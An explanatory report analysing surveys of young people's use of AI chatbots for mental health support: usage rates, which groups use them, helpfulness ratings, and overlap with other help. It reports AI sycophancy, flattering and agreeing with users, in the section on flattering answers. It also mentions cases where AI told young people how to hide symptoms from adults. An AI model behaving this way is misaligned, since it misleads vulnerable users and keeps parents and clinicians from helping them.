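These choices matter most for the review's estimate that 21% of young people use AI for mental health. That estimate matches the average of four figures: 12% from Common Sense Media, 13.1% from the first American survey, 23% from Internet Matters, and 36% from the software company Norton. The Norton figure is the share of parents who said that their child used AI for emotional support or companionship. Dropping it, and using 3% for Internet Matters, would reduce the average to about 9%. This shows how much the result depends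 on which answers the reviewers picked, but 9% isn't a better estimate, because the denominators still differ.

### Use in late 2026

OxWell's students answered in spring 2025, and Okechukwu and colleagues expect that use has grown since. The best evidence is the rise from 13.1% to 19.2% between the two American surveys. Nearly all of that rise seems to have been among under-18s. Repeating the earlier subtraction with the November figures gives about 16% for ages 12 to 17, double the 7.8% of early 2025. The figure for ages 18 to 21 rose only from 22.2% to 24.1%. The first survey included just 147 people in the older group, so their trend is uncertain, but the doubling among under-18s is too large to be due to chance.

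The growth was in occasional use. In the first survey, 65.5% of users asked for advice at least monthly, compared with 42.8% in the second. As shares of all respondents, that is 8.6% and 8.2%, so monthly use did not grow. Many young people may have tried a chatbot once or twice over those months. But the second survey added "stressed" to the question, and stress before an exam is common enough to bring in many light users. McBain and colleagues acknowledge that the wording differed slightly, and they used one panel where the first survey had used two. The true growth could therefore be smaller than it looks.

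If use in English schools rose from OxWell's 2.7% by the same proportion as in the whole American sample, it would have reached 4% by November 2025. If it doubled, as it did among the American under-18s, it would have reached about 5.5%. Another year of growth would take it to roughly 7% at the first rate, or 15% at the second, by December 2026. The 15% figure is doubtful, because such early growth usually slows and the new wording may explain some of the American rise.

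Surveys from 2026 confirm that use is common, but none asked English teenagers the same question as an earlier survey. *Young Australians turning to AI for mental health help* (Wark, 2026) reports that 29% of teenagers in a New South Wales poll were using generative AI for their mental health. The Cibyl and Bath figures are for university students and graduates.

If OxWell repeated its question in late 2026, the figure would probably be higher than 2.7%, and between 4% and 8% seems most likely. It would probably be a good deal higher if teenagers were asked, in everyday words, about asking a chatbot for advice when upset. The figure was about 16% among the American under-18s a year earlier and 21% among the Ontario pupils, so one in five is a reasonable guess for English teenagers, although no survey has yet asked a random sample of them that question.

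## Which students turned to AI?

Ethnicity was the strongest predictor of chatbot use in the OxWell data. The odds of use were more than three times as high for Asian students, and for students in the survey's "other" ethnic group, as for otherwise similar White students. Trans and gender-diverse students also reported more use, as did students who were anxious or depressed, lonely, or often hungry at home.

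The doubts about the 2.7% figure matter less when comparing groups. If the tick-box missed two out of three users in every group, all the rates would be too low, but the ratios would barely change. The ratios would be misleading only if groups read the question differently, for example if Asian students were more willing than White students to call a chat with ChatGPT "mental health support".

### Results of the regression

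Okechukwu and colleagues ran the regression on the 22,659 students with complete answers on all ten characteristics, which they group into three categories: identity, mental health and self-harm, and social adversity. The table lists the statistically significant links (those whose 95% confidence interval excludes 1). The last column shows what each odds ratio would mean for a student who would otherwise have had a 2% chance of using a chatbot for support.

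| Group of characteristics | Characteristic | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | Chance of use, if otherwise 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Asian or Asian British | 3.27 | 2.64 to 4.04 | 6.3% |
| Identity | Other ethnic group | 3.27 | 2.44 to 4.33 | 6.3% |
| Identity | Trans or gender diverse | 2.24 | 1.61 to 3.09 | 4.4% |
| Mental health and self-harm | Anxiety and depression symptoms (per standard deviation on the RCADS-25) | 1.46 | 1.32 to 1.62 | 2.9% |
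| Mental health and self-harm | Ever self-harmed | 1.39 | 1.09 to 1.78 | 2.8% |
| Social adversity | Often went hungry | 1.87 | 1.18 to 2.85 | 3.7% |
| Social adversity | Often lonely | 1.58 | 1.20 to 2.10 | 3.1% |
| Social adversity | Bullying 2 or 3 times a month | 1.57 | 1.05 to 2.28 | 3.1% |
| Social adversity | Bullying once, twice or a few times in recent months | 1.42 | 1.14 to 1.76 | 2.8% |

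Black students and students of mixed ethnicity also had significantly higher odds than White students, but the differences were smaller.

Converting an odds ratio to a probability starts with the odds. A 2% chance means odds of 2 to 98, or 0.0204. Multiplying by 3.27, the odds ratio for Asian students, gives 0.0667, and dividing that by 1.0667 gives a probability of 6.3%. The ends of the confidence interval give 5.1% and 7.6%. Even at the upper end, more than nine in ten such students would not have used a chatbot for support.

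The 2% is a realistic starting point. If the adjusted ratios are close to the raw differences between groups, a little under 2% of the White students in the sample had used a chatbot for support, compared with 5% or 6% of the Asian students. White students would then make up less than half of the users, although they were 68% of the sample.

A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. On a bell-shaped curve, about one person in six scores more than one standard deviation above average. The difference in the odds of turning to AI between Asian and White students was about as large as the difference between students whose RCADS-25 scores were three standard deviations apart.

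In this kind of regression, the odds ratios for different characteristics multiply. Compared with the student with the 2% chance, an Asian student who was often lonely, had self-harmed and scored one standard deviation higher for symptoms would have about 10.5 times the odds of use, which gives a chance of about 18%. Most students with all four characteristics would therefore still be non-users. This estimate assumes that the characteristics don't strengthen or weaken each other's effects.

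### Could chance or false answers explain these links?

The analyses were exploratory and involved many comparisons. The regression on use contains roughly 20, because several of the ten characteristics have more than two categories. Even if there were no real differences, about one of these comparisons would be significant by chance. The article mentions no correction for multiple comparisons.

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one, divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, a link would count only if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 0.25% of the time. By a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals, the links with ethnicity, gender diversity and symptoms pass easily, and those with loneliness and occasional bullying pass narrowly. The links with going hungry (0.5%), self-harm (0.9%) and bullying two or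 three times a month (2%) fail. If the comparisons in the paper's other two regressions were also counted, the threshold would be stricter, and the links with loneliness and occasional bullying would fail too.

This correction is strict, so a link that fails it may still be real. The link with self-harm, for instance, fits the wider pattern of more use among distressed students. But the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for a link with ethnicity, which would also remain after properly accounting for the grouping of students by school. Even if that made the interval for Asian students three times as wide on the logarithmic scale, it would run from about 1.7 to 6.2.

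False answers are a bigger worry for small groups. About 650 students in the sample were trans or gender diverse. At the overall rate, about 18 of them would have used a chatbot for support. If another 20 students had picked that gender option as a joke and also ticked the chatbot box, they would have doubled the group's odds. But students who answer as a joke would probably also claim the most frequent bullying, and reporting such bullying had no significant link with chatbot use. This suggests there were too few of them to explain the result for trans and gender-diverse students.

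### Gender, age, neurodivergence and frequent bullying

Okechukwu and colleagues do not list gender, key stage, neurodivergence, or parents' mental health and substance use among the significant results. A factor may be missing because there was no difference or because the sample was too small to detect one. With about 600 users, split fairly evenly between girls and boys, an odds ratio above roughly 1.2 would normally have been significant, so any gender difference is probably small.

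By contrast, McBain and colleagues found in their second survey that American girls and young women had about twice the odds of using chatbots for support as their male peers (adjusted odds ratio 2.10, 95% confidence interval 1.36 to 3.23). They suggest this may be because mental health conditions are more common among females. Unlike theirs, OxWell's regression included symptoms, so it compared girls with boys who were about equally anxious or depressed. The two results could both be right if girls use chatbots for support more often than boys overall, but no more often than boys with the same level of symptoms.

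The same reasoning may apply to neurodivergence. The University of Bath found more use among students with a declared disability, a category that at British universities can include autism, ADHD and mental health conditions. In OxWell, any extra use among neurodivergent students may have been attributed to symptoms, loneliness or bullying instead.

The findings on age are harder to reconcile. In the American survey, 15- to 17-year-olds had 2.84 times the odds of use of 12- to 14-year-olds (1.53 to 5.28). Symptoms become more common with age, but adjusting for them seems unlikely to remove a difference that large. McBain and colleagues also point to older teenagers' better access to smartphones and weaker parental supervision. Yet their youngest group included only 23 users. In another American survey, of more than 5,500 students, by the Jed Foundation (2026), a charity that works to prevent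 suicide among young people, high school students used AI more overall, but middle school students were more likely to use it when sad, stressed or lonely. It is therefore not safe to assume that use in England rises greatly between 11 and 18.

Only less frequent bullying was significantly linked with AI use. Frequent bullying is unlikely to prompt less use than occasional bullying, so probably either too few students reported it for a clear result, or their loneliness and symptoms accounted for most of their extra use. MindSite News reports that in the Surgo Health survey of Americans aged 13 to 24, young people who had experienced bullying or violence at home were among the heaviest users of AI. The heaviest users made up only about 9% of young people using AI, so the result may not hold for the occasional users whom OxWell also counted.

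### Why was use higher among ethnic minority students?

Okechukwu and colleagues don't explain the ethnic differences. Their regression did not include students' access to services, their attitudes to mental illness, their worries about privacy or how much they used chatbots for other purposes. Most of the evidence on these possible explanations comes from the United States, where ethnic groups have different histories and the health system works differently.

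Some groups may use chatbots more for everything. Black and Hispanic teenagers in the US were slightly more likely than White teenagers to use them every day, according to Pew Research Center data in Scientific American. In England, however, this could explain only part of the threefold difference between Asian and White students. If about 60% of White students had ever used a chatbot, roughly the share among all UK children in the Internet Matters survey, Asian students would be only 1.7 times as likely to have used one even if all of them had. General use could explain the rest only if Asian students also used chatbots much more often or for more personal subjects.

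Poor access to other help could also explain the differences between ethnic groups. The Jed Foundation, which worked with Surgo Health on its survey, reports that young people were two to three times as likely as others to have used AI for their mental health if their caregivers had not supported them when they asked for help, or if they did not know that they could get professional help. The survey also found that 65% of users had turned to AI because they had no one they trusted to confide in. These results link AI use to a lack of support, but they don't show that this accounts for the ethnic differences. In OxWell, Asian users were more likely than White users to want additional help, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it.

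Explanations based on stigma and privacy are mostly conjecture. A student who expects relatives to disapprove of therapy, or who fears that a school counsellor will phone home, has a reason to prefer a chatbot. If such fears were more common in some ethnic groups, users from those groups should be less likely to tell anyone about the chatbot. McBain and colleagues found that, compared with White users, the odds of having told someone were lower among Black users (odds ratio 0.57), Hispanic users (0.46) and users from other groups (0.33), but all three confidence intervals include 1, and the analysis covered only 184 users.

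The American results on chatbot use only partly match OxWell's. Respondents outside the Black, Hispanic and White categories, a group that would include Asian Americans, had 2.50 times White respondents' odds of having asked a chatbot for advice (1.22 to 5.13), but there were only 68 people in that group. Black respondents were no more likely than White ones to have asked (0.79, 0.40 to 1.55). Among users, though, Black respondents had 5.45 times White respondents' odds of asking at least monthly (1.44 to 20.66). McBain and colleagues suggest that Black users may find professionals less responsive to their needs or have less access to them, but they caution that the sample was small, with 16 Black users.

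Researchers could use OxWell's data on other sources of help to test whether poor access is the main reason for the gap between Asian and White students. If it is, the gap should shrink among students who had received the same kinds of help. If the gap stays at about threefold, general chatbot use, stigma and privacy become more likely explanations.

### Distress and hardship in other surveys

Other surveys also found that young people in difficulty use chatbots for support more than their peers do. At Bath, more than a third of students with very low wellbeing had done so, compared with a quarter of all respondents. The Youth Endowment Fund found that 38% of teenage victims of serious violence and 44% of teenagers who had committed it had used a chatbot for support, compared with 23% of other teenagers. For victims, the odds ratio is about 2, unadjusted for other differences.

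These young people also used more help of other kinds. In the Fund's survey, around nine in ten of those affected by serious violence had gone online for advice or support of any kind, nearly twice the 48% among other teenagers. The gap in chatbot use was, if anything, proportionally smaller. In the American survey, young people who had talked to a physician about their mental health in the past six months had 1.89 times the odds of having asked a chatbot for advice (1.18 to 3.03). Teenagers with more problems seem to look for more help in general, including from chatbots.

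### Does distress lead to chatbot use, or chatbot use to distress?

Langreo (2026) reported in Education Week's *Students Who Turn to AI for Emotional Support Report Worse Mental Health* that some student uses of AI are associated with worse mental health and wellbeing. In the Jed Foundation's data on 5,500 students, those who used AI for emotional support, advice on problems or companionship had poorer mental health, were lonelier and had a greater history of suicidal thoughts and behaviour. Kayla Anderson, who led that research, says in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) that the data don't show whether AI use contributes to poor mental health or whether students already in distress turn to AI.

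Part of the link comes from how researchers define use. One of the Jed Foundation's categories was using AI when sad, stressed or lonely, which a student who rarely feels that way has few chances to do. A student who feels fine also has little reason to seek mental health support from ChatGPT or anyone else. In OxWell's 2023 wave, students with elevated symptoms were about two and a half times as likely as other students to report help from at least one of the 18 sources. Most of those sources were people, such as parents and counsellors, and the association doesn't suggest that they caused the symptoms.

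The OxWell regression compared chatbot users with all non-users, including students who had wanted no help. It would be fairer to compare them with students who had looked for help only from other sources.

The survey questions also don't show whether students' symptoms or self-harm came before their chatbot use. Students reported chatbot use over the past year, but their symptom scores describe how they felt around the time of the survey, so the chatbot use may have come first. The question on self-harm covered their whole lives, so an 18-year-old may have self-harmed years before ChatGPT existed.

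Most of the difference in symptoms probably arose because distressed students looked for help, or because other problems led to both the distress and the chatbot use. An odds ratio of 1.46 per standard deviation means that users scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher for symptoms than otherwise similar non-users, if scores in both groups follow a bell-shaped curve. If chatbots had caused all of that difference, they would have raised the average user's symptoms by 0.4 standard deviations, which is hard to believe if many users, like most of those in the second American survey, asked for help less than once a month.

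Chatbots could still have made some users worse. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data suggest the link may run both ways, with struggling teenagers turning to AI and the AI adding to their difficulties. If chatbots had raised symptoms by a full standard deviation in one user out of ten and had no effect on the rest, the average difference would have grown by only 0.1 standard deviations. In a survey like OxWell, that would look the same as a slightly stronger tendency for distressed students to seek help.

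## What does it mean that 55.9% found it helpful?

Of the 580 users who rated the support they got from a chatbot, 324 called it helpful. The ratings reflect how satisfied users were, looking back over the past year. They can't show whether the advice was accurate or whether anyone's anxiety or depression improved.

### Users who gave no rating

Of the 662 users, 82 did not rate the support. If none of them had found it helpful, the share among all users would be 48.9% (324 of 662). If all of them had, it would be 61.3% (406 of 662). The share would drop below half only if fewer than seven of the 82 had found the chatbot helpful, so most users probably found it helpful. Chance could shift the result by about four percentage points either way.

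The missing ratings matter more for the negative answers. The 74 users who chose "Unhelpful" were 12.8% of those who gave a rating, but the share among all users could be anywhere from 11.2% to 23.6%. Students may have skipped the rating because they had asked ChatGPT a single question months earlier and had no opinion, or because they had had an upsetting exchange and didn't want to think about it.

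### Why do American surveys report nine in ten?

In the first American survey by McBain and colleagues, in early 2025, 92.7% of users said the advice was somewhat or very helpful. In their second, in November, 91.7% did. OxWell's figure is probably lower mostly because it offered different answers. The American surveys offered "very helpful", "somewhat helpful" and "not helpful", with no neutral option. A teenager who thought the advice was fine but made little difference would probably have picked "somewhat helpful". In OxWell, the same teenager could pick "Neither helpful nor unhelpful", as 182 users did. If all 182 had been counted as positive, OxWell's figure would have been 87.2%.

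In November 2025, only 25.0% of the American users called the advice very helpful, while 66.7% called it somewhat helpful and 8.3% not helpful. The result was similar in the first survey, where McBain and colleagues found that 31 of 112 users (28%, before weighting) answered "very helpful".

Surgo Health's survey of Americans aged 13 to 24 also suggests that the scale matters. It ran in October and November 2025, around the same time as the second survey by McBain and colleagues. Yet MacPhee and Sgaier report in *AI Can Be A Bridge To Care* that half of the young people felt neutral or negative about the support they got from AI. The equivalent figure in OxWell is 44.1%. One in three also wished they had not used AI for this purpose, which OxWell did not measure. The Surgo Health figures cover only young people who had turned to AI for a mental health struggle, probably no more than about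 160, and they may have been harder to satisfy than someone nervous about a test.

MacPhee and Sgaier, who run the Jed Foundation and Surgo Health, conclude that young people are not finding AI helpful for their mental health. Okechukwu and colleagues conclude from a similar split in responses that chatbots may have a place in youth mental health support. They disagree mostly about how to count the neutral answers and whether satisfying half of users is good enough.

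### How do chatbots compare with other sources of help?

OxWell students rated chatbots at least as highly as social media, helplines and official websites in 2025. They rated every source of support they had used with the same three options. Fazel and Patel present the ratings for formal, semi-formal, informal and digital support as bar charts without percentages, and give an exact figure only for social media, which 47% of those who had used it for support found helpful. Chatbots scored nine percentage points higher, too large a gap to be due to chance. About as many students chose the neutral answer as "Helpful" for helplines and official websites, so at most half can have found them helpful.

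The most recent published percentages for people and services come from the 2023 wave, which White and colleagues analysed. Students in that wave rated helpfulness on a five-point scale from "not helpful at all" to "very helpful". The researchers counted the top three points, including "just about helpful enough", as helpful.

| Source of support | Wave | Share of its users who found it helpful | Lowest answer that counted as helpful |
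|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbots | 2025 | 55.9% | "Helpful" |
| Social media | 2025 | 47% | "Helpful" |
| Friends, parents and other family | 2023 | 87.4% to 91.1% | "Just about helpful enough" |
| School staff outside the mental health team | 2023 | 81.8% | "Just about helpful enough" |
| Peer mentors at school | 2023 | 74.1% | "Just about helpful enough" |
| CAMHS | 2023 | 55.5% | "Just about helpful enough" |
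| Helplines and online sources | 2023 | Just over half | "Just about helpful enough" |

The almost identical figures for chatbots and CAMHS don't show that students found ChatGPT as useful as specialist care, because the two were rated on different scales. In 2023, a student with a lukewarm view of CAMHS could count as satisfied, but in 2025 one who felt lukewarm about ChatGPT probably chose the neutral answer. Chatbots might well have scored higher than CAMHS on the same scale.

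Even that would not make them better, because CAMHS treats much more serious problems. A student who asks ChatGPT how to calm down before a maths exam is easier to satisfy than one with severe depression. Among students with elevated symptoms of anxiety and depression, only 49.8% of those who had used CAMHS found it helpful. White and colleagues point out that someone with moderate to severe depression may not find any support helpful, even when it is a necessary part of their treatment.

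Ratings also depend on who gives them. White and colleagues found that students who had found their parents, their school's mental health team or CAMHS helpful were more likely to rate other sources as helpful too. It would be fairer to compare how the same students rated a chatbot and, say, a GP. OxWell collected both kinds of rating from many of the 305 users who had also used formal services, but Okechukwu and colleagues do not report this comparison.

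### Did some groups find chatbots more helpful than others?

Okechukwu and colleagues ran a regression on the 541 users who rated the support and answered the questions on all ten characteristics. Only Asian students differed significantly, with 2.14 times the odds of White students of finding chatbots helpful (95% confidence interval 1.33 to 3.50). If half of the White users found them helpful, 68% of otherwise similar Asian users would too (57% to 78% across the confidence interval).

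The article does not explain this difference. In a US survey in June 2026, the Pew Research Center found that Asian adults were the only racial or ethnic group in which more people said chatbots help than said they hurt those who use them for some kinds of social and mental health support. Those were American adults' opinions about chatbots in general. But if Asian students in England also had more favourable expectations of AI, that could have affected both their use of it and their ratings.

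Chatbots may have helped some groups more than others, even though no other differences were significant. Splitting the users evenly into two groups, such as girls and boys, would leave about 270 in each. If 50% of one group and 62% of the other had found chatbots helpful, a sample of this size would miss the difference about one time in five.

Differences are even harder to detect in small groups. In 2023, 40.0% of students who were gender diverse or did not disclose their gender found CAMHS helpful, compared with 55.5% of all students who had used it. If there was a similar gap for chatbots in 2025, and 40 of the 541 users were trans or gender diverse, the regression would have failed to detect it about half the time.

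The regression also combined the neutral and negative answers. If lonely students were twice as likely as others to call chatbots unhelpful, but less likely to give a neutral answer, the two differences could cancel out. Analysing the 74 "Unhelpful" ratings separately would be a better way to look for groups that had bad experiences, but so few ratings could reveal only large differences.

The American surveys show how unstable such comparisons can be. In the first survey, Black users had much lower odds than White users of calling the advice helpful (adjusted odds ratio 0.15, 95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.65), and McBain and colleagues suggested that chatbots might lack cultural competency. But only eight users in the whole survey chose "not helpful". In the second survey, all 16 Black users gave answers on the same side of the scale, almost certainly the positive side, and no group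 differed significantly from any other.

### What do users value?

OxWell did not ask students why a chatbot had or hadn't helped. Interviews suggest that many users value having somewhere to talk as well as the advice. In Dolan (2025), *Generative AI chatbots like ChatGPT can act as an "emotional sanctuary"*, users said chatbots gave them emotional sanctuary and insightful guidance. Respondents to a survey, *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, used chatbots as an empathic sounding board, to ease acute discomfort and to reflect on their feelings. Shums Alikhan of Surgo Health told Crisis Now about a young person who said that having someone to talk to "felt better than getting advice".

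Teenagers who self-injure gave more mixed accounts in *Navigating self-injury in a digital world*. They used AI to get feedback, explore their emotions and keep things confidential, and many were embarrassed or ambivalent about it. They also complained about generic replies and rigid safety filters.

Some studies recruit only people who already like using chatbots. For example, *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied 270 adults who regularly used ChatGPT for emotional support, which excluded anyone who gave up after one bad reply. OxWell included such students, so its 55.9% is a better guide to how people react when they try a chatbot.

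### Do flattering answers raise the ratings?

Language models tend to agree with users and praise them, which researchers call sycophancy. McBain and colleagues warn that high ratings may reflect this tendency rather than the quality of the advice. A student who has fallen out with a friend may feel better, and so rate the reply more highly, if ChatGPT takes her side than if it asks what she said to her friend, even though the question might do more to mend the friendship.

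Some young people dislike the flattery. One told Surgo Health, as MindSite News reports, "It didn't challenge me. It just tells me what I want to hear." Flattery could therefore raise some users' ratings and lower others', but none of these surveys measured either effect.

Experiments that hide who wrote an answer suggest that flattery isn't the only reason people like AI advice. Brandtzaeg and Skjuve (2026), in *AI aversion?*, asked 440 Norwegians aged 17 to 21 to rate answers to questions that young people had sent to an online advice service. Each question had one answer written by a health professional and one generated by ChatGPT in May 2023. Participants who did not know the source rated ChatGPT's answers higher for clarity, relevance, usefulness and making the person feel "seen and heard". In their comments, participants praised ChatGPT's answers more often for qualities such as clear,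 concrete advice (52%, against 28% for the professionals' answers) and the professionals' answers more often for warmth and understanding (38% against 14%).

When the researchers labelled the answers by source, the share of participants who favoured ChatGPT's fell from 39% to 24%, while the share who favoured the professionals' rose from 27% to 46%. The rest recommended both. The wording of the answers was essentially the same, so a rating partly measures what people think of AI. OxWell's students knew they were using a chatbot, and some may have rated it lower for that reason.

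In *The Role of AI in Peer Support for Young People*, Young, Jawara and colleagues (2024) had 622 young people judge answers without knowing who wrote them. They preferred AI's answers on relationships, self-expression and physical health, but preferred adult mentors' answers on suicidal thoughts, as Brandtzaeg and Skjuve note. The Norwegian experiment left out suicide, eating disorders and sexual abuse. Both experiments also tested single replies to someone else's question, so they provide little evidence about flattery in a long conversation about the user's own life.

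### Relief, accuracy and recovery

A chatbot can make someone feel better for an evening without solving the problem. The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* (2026) reports that short-term relief was common in the Surgo Health survey but did not consistently lead to a positive experience over time. MacPhee and Sgaier quote a participant who felt slightly better afterwards but compared it to "putting a band-aid on a giant gash". If he had taken the OxWell survey, he could reasonably have ticked any of the three boxes, depending on whether he was thinking of the immediate relief or the months that followed.

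Students also can't easily judge whether a chatbot's answer is accurate. A 14-year-old who asks whether it is safe to suddenly stop taking an antidepressant may find a confident, friendly answer helpful without knowing that it is wrong. A student might also have rated harmful advice as helpful because it was what they wanted. MacPhee and Sgaier mention cases in which AI told young people how to hide their symptoms from adults. Another student might have ticked "Unhelpful" because the chatbot urged her to tell a parent about self-harm she wanted to keep secret, even if that was good advice.

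The rating also can't show whether chatbots improved students' mental health. People tend to look for help when they feel worst, and many would feel better a few weeks later anyway. A student who asked ChatGPT about panic attacks in January and had fewer by March might credit the chatbot even if it made no difference. Finding out whether chatbots help would require comparing students who used them with similar teenagers who didn't, as in a clinical trial.

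## Did AI replace other help, and was it enough?

Of the 662 chatbot users, 610 (92.1%) had also had support from somewhere else in the past year, and 63.2% of those who answered wanted more support than they got. Okechukwu and colleagues conclude that chatbots supplement other help rather than replace it, and that they may meet some of the unmet need for support but not all of it. The high share with other support doesn't rule out substitution, because a student who has other help may still use a chatbot instead of getting more of it.

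### How the researchers sorted users

Okechukwu and colleagues sorted users into five groups by the most formal other help each student had ticked. A student who had seen a GP, confided in a friend and read a mental health website went into the formal group because of the GP. The table combines the semi-formal and informal groups.

| Most formal help besides the chatbot | Users | Share of the 662 |
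|---|---|---|
| Formal (health or social care) | 305 | 46.1% |
| Semi-formal or informal (school, community, family or friends) | 248 | 37.5% |
| Other online sources only | 57 | 8.6% |
| None | 52 | 7.9% |

The article gives the 305, the 52 and a combined 16.5% for users who had only online support. The other figures follow by subtraction.

The 610 include 57 students whose only other source of help was online, such as a social media account. The other 553 (83.5% of all users) had help from family, friends, school, the community or health and social care. This split doesn't neatly separate people from software, because OxWell counts helplines as digital sources, and a person may answer a helpline.

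Students have only one label each, so the groups also don't show how much help they had. A student who saw a GP once and wrote to ChatGPT every night is in the same group as one who had weekly therapy and asked ChatGPT a single question.

The 52 AI-only users made up 0.2% of the sample, or about one for each participating school or college. Okechukwu and colleagues consider all students who had only online support clinically relevant, because conventional services may find them harder to identify. But some of the 52 may have had only a passing worry, and others may have skipped the questions about family, school and doctors. A regression like the one for chatbot use, which has about 20 comparisons, would need about 200 AI-only users by a common rule of thumb. To find that many, OxWell would have to survey nearly four times as many students.

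### Teenagers who get help often have several sources

The 2023 study by White and colleagues gives some idea of what support students normally use. It mapped 18 sources of support, linking any two that the same students had used. Of 23,927 students, 6,449 (27.0%) had received support, and 3,658 of those (56.7%) had used more than one source. Of all students, 23.1% had received informal help, 9.7% semi-formal help and 6.8% formal help. Students who had used formal services tended to have used the most sources.

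Users of a typical source are more likely to have other help than help-seekers in general, because a student with five sources appears among the users of all five, while a student with one source appears only once. The 92.1% describes users of one source, chatbots, and the 56.7% describes everyone who got help, so the gap between them does not show that chatbots are unusually likely to be used alongside other help.

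For 2023, White and colleagues report how many students used each of seven kinds of support, from parents to GPs. These numbers add up to 10,007. Only 2,791 students had a single source, so they account for at most 28% of that total. On average, then, at least 72% of a source's users also had another source, compared with 56.7% of all help-seekers.

The new questionnaire probably raised the 92.1% further, because it recorded much more help than the old one. Fazel and Patel report that 44% of students had support from a parent in 2025, compared with 13.9% in 2023. The figure rose from 12% to 34% for friends and from 2.6% to 9% for GPs. With nearly half of all students reporting support from a parent, most users of any digital source will also have "another source".

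The share of chatbot users who had used formal services, 46.1%, is more informative. Among all secondary students who answered, the shares for each formal service add up to only 42%, and that total must count many students more than once. Chatbot users were therefore probably much more likely than the average student to have had formal help. That fits the evidence that they were more distressed, and it means many of them were already in contact with a professional.

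### Why overlap doesn't rule out replacement

A chatbot replaces other help if the student would otherwise have sought that help. Suppose a girl sees a school counsellor about bullying in October, then asks ChatGPT about her eating in February because she can't face telling the counsellor. She counts as using the chatbot in addition to other help, even though it took the place of a conversation with an adult. A boy who has asked only ChatGPT about his panic attacks seems to be using it instead of other help, but it hasn't replaced any if he would otherwise have kept quiet.

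OxWell has no dates for the different kinds of help, so it can't show which came first or whether they were for the same problem. White and colleagues faced the same limit in 2023, but they asked students whether a service had turned them away and whether they had changed their mind before getting help. Asking chatbot users the same questions would help identify students who tried ChatGPT after CAMHS rejected them, or who gave up on seeing a counsellor because they had ChatGPT.

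The small number of AI-only users suggests that, in early 2025, most distressed students without other support didn't report using a chatbot for support either. In 2023, about 5,200 of the 9,094 students with elevated symptoms of anxiety and depression reported no support. The more generous 2025 questions would have produced a smaller number, but surely one far above the 52 AI-only users.

The wording of the question may explain part of this. Students who don't think of their chats with ChatGPT as mental health support may not have ticked the box, and they may also be less likely to have talked to anyone else. This is an inference, since OxWell has no data on such students, but counting them could change the result a good deal. If there were two of them for every user who ticked the box, and only half had other help, the share of all users with other help would fall from 92% to 64%.

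### Do people who use AI see professionals less?

Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, surveyed 1,805 US adults aged 18 to 49 through a commercial online panel in October 2025. Of these, 638 used AI for mental health concerns on at least one day in a typical week, and 511 of those had seen a mental health professional at some point. The researchers asked the 511 whether their visits had changed since they started using AI.

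| Group of AI users | Number | Less often | About the same | More often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All who had ever seen a professional | 511 | 28.4% | 57.3% | 14.3% |
| Currently seeing one | 172 | 15.7% | 58.7% | 25.6% |
| Saw one only in the past | 339 | 34.8% | 56.6% | 8.6% |
| Heavy AI users | 83 | 50.6% | 37.3% | 12.0% |
| Other AI users | 428 | 24.1% | 61.2% | 14.7% |

Heavy users were those who used AI for mental health every day, or for longer sessions on several days a week.

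More than a quarter saw a professional less often, and 118 of those 145 people had stopped entirely. People stop therapy for many reasons, such as recovery, cost or a therapist moving away, and some of these people would have stopped without AI. Ueda and colleagues had no comparison group of people who didn't use AI, and they warn that the answers describe perceived changes and can't establish the cause. The result for heavy users is equally hard to interpret, because some may have dropped their therapist after spending long hours with a chatbot, while others may have turned to it after losing their therapist.

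Among people still in treatment, more had increased their visits than had reduced them. That isn't good evidence that AI encourages therapy, because the group excludes everyone who quit treatment.

The survey does show how OxWell's method could miss replacement. Twenty-seven people still saw a professional, but less often than before. OxWell would have counted each of them as a user with formal support, and so as evidence that AI supplements other help.

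The size of the effect may be quite different among English teenagers. American adults usually arrange their own therapy and often pay for it, so they have more reason to compare it with a cheap chatbot. A 14-year-old in England pays nothing for CAMHS but usually depends on an adult for a referral. Teenagers get most of their support from parents and friends, so a chatbot may be more likely to replace a talk with a parent than an appointment, though neither survey measured this.

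### Most American users told nobody

In the November 2025 survey by McBain and colleagues, 63.3% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told no one about it. 28.0% had told a friend and 16.4% had told a trusted adult, such as a parent, teacher or physician. Some had told both.

Users who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health were no more likely to have told anyone about their chatbot use (adjusted odds ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.43 to 2.35). There were only 54 of them, so a real difference in either direction is possible. But the result gives no reason to assume that contact with a professional leads users to disclose their chatbot use. If OxWell's users told adults as rarely as the Americans did, about 255 of the 305 who had formal help would not have told any trusted adult. McBain and colleagues point out that a clinician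 who doesn't know about the chatbot use can't correct bad advice from it.

Some of this silence may mean little. More than half of the American users asked for such advice less than once a month, and few teenagers would mention a single question about exam nerves. McBain and colleagues also know of no comparable figures on how many young people tell their parents when they get help from a human professional.

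Privacy may still be part of the attraction. Fazel and Patel report that 57% of students did not know whether their parents would be told if they used mental health support. They add that many young people who are unsure about this choose not to seek help. A student can ask ChatGPT about self-harm without first finding out the school's policy. The chatbot might replace a counsellor for such a student, or the student might otherwise have told no one.

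### Is 63.2% a high figure?

Of the 649 users who answered the question, 410 (63.2%) wanted additional support. If the 13 who did not answer had done so, the share would have been between 61.9% and 63.9%. The margin of error is about four percentage points either way.

Okechukwu and colleagues report this figure only for chatbot users. It would be easier to interpret alongside the same figure for students who had used a GP, a teacher or social media. Researchers could make that comparison, because all students could answer the question. A fair comparison would also have to match students by their symptoms, because those in more distress are likely to want more help, whatever they have already tried.

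In a separate question, which young advisers had proposed, 30% of OxWell students said they would have liked support to help a friend with mental health difficulties, and 19% wanted it to help a family member. These answers concern other people's problems, so they can't be compared directly with the 63.2%, but they suggest that wanting more support was also common among students who had never asked a chatbot for any.

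The analysis also doesn't show what kind of help the 410 wanted, because it reduces their answers to whether they wanted any. A student who wanted a CAMHS psychiatrist counts the same as one who wanted more time with her father. Many may have wanted help from family or friends, since Fazel and Patel describe them as a "primary and preferred route", not just a fallback when services are unavailable. They also found that students often turned to form tutors and other teachers, whose main job is not mental health.

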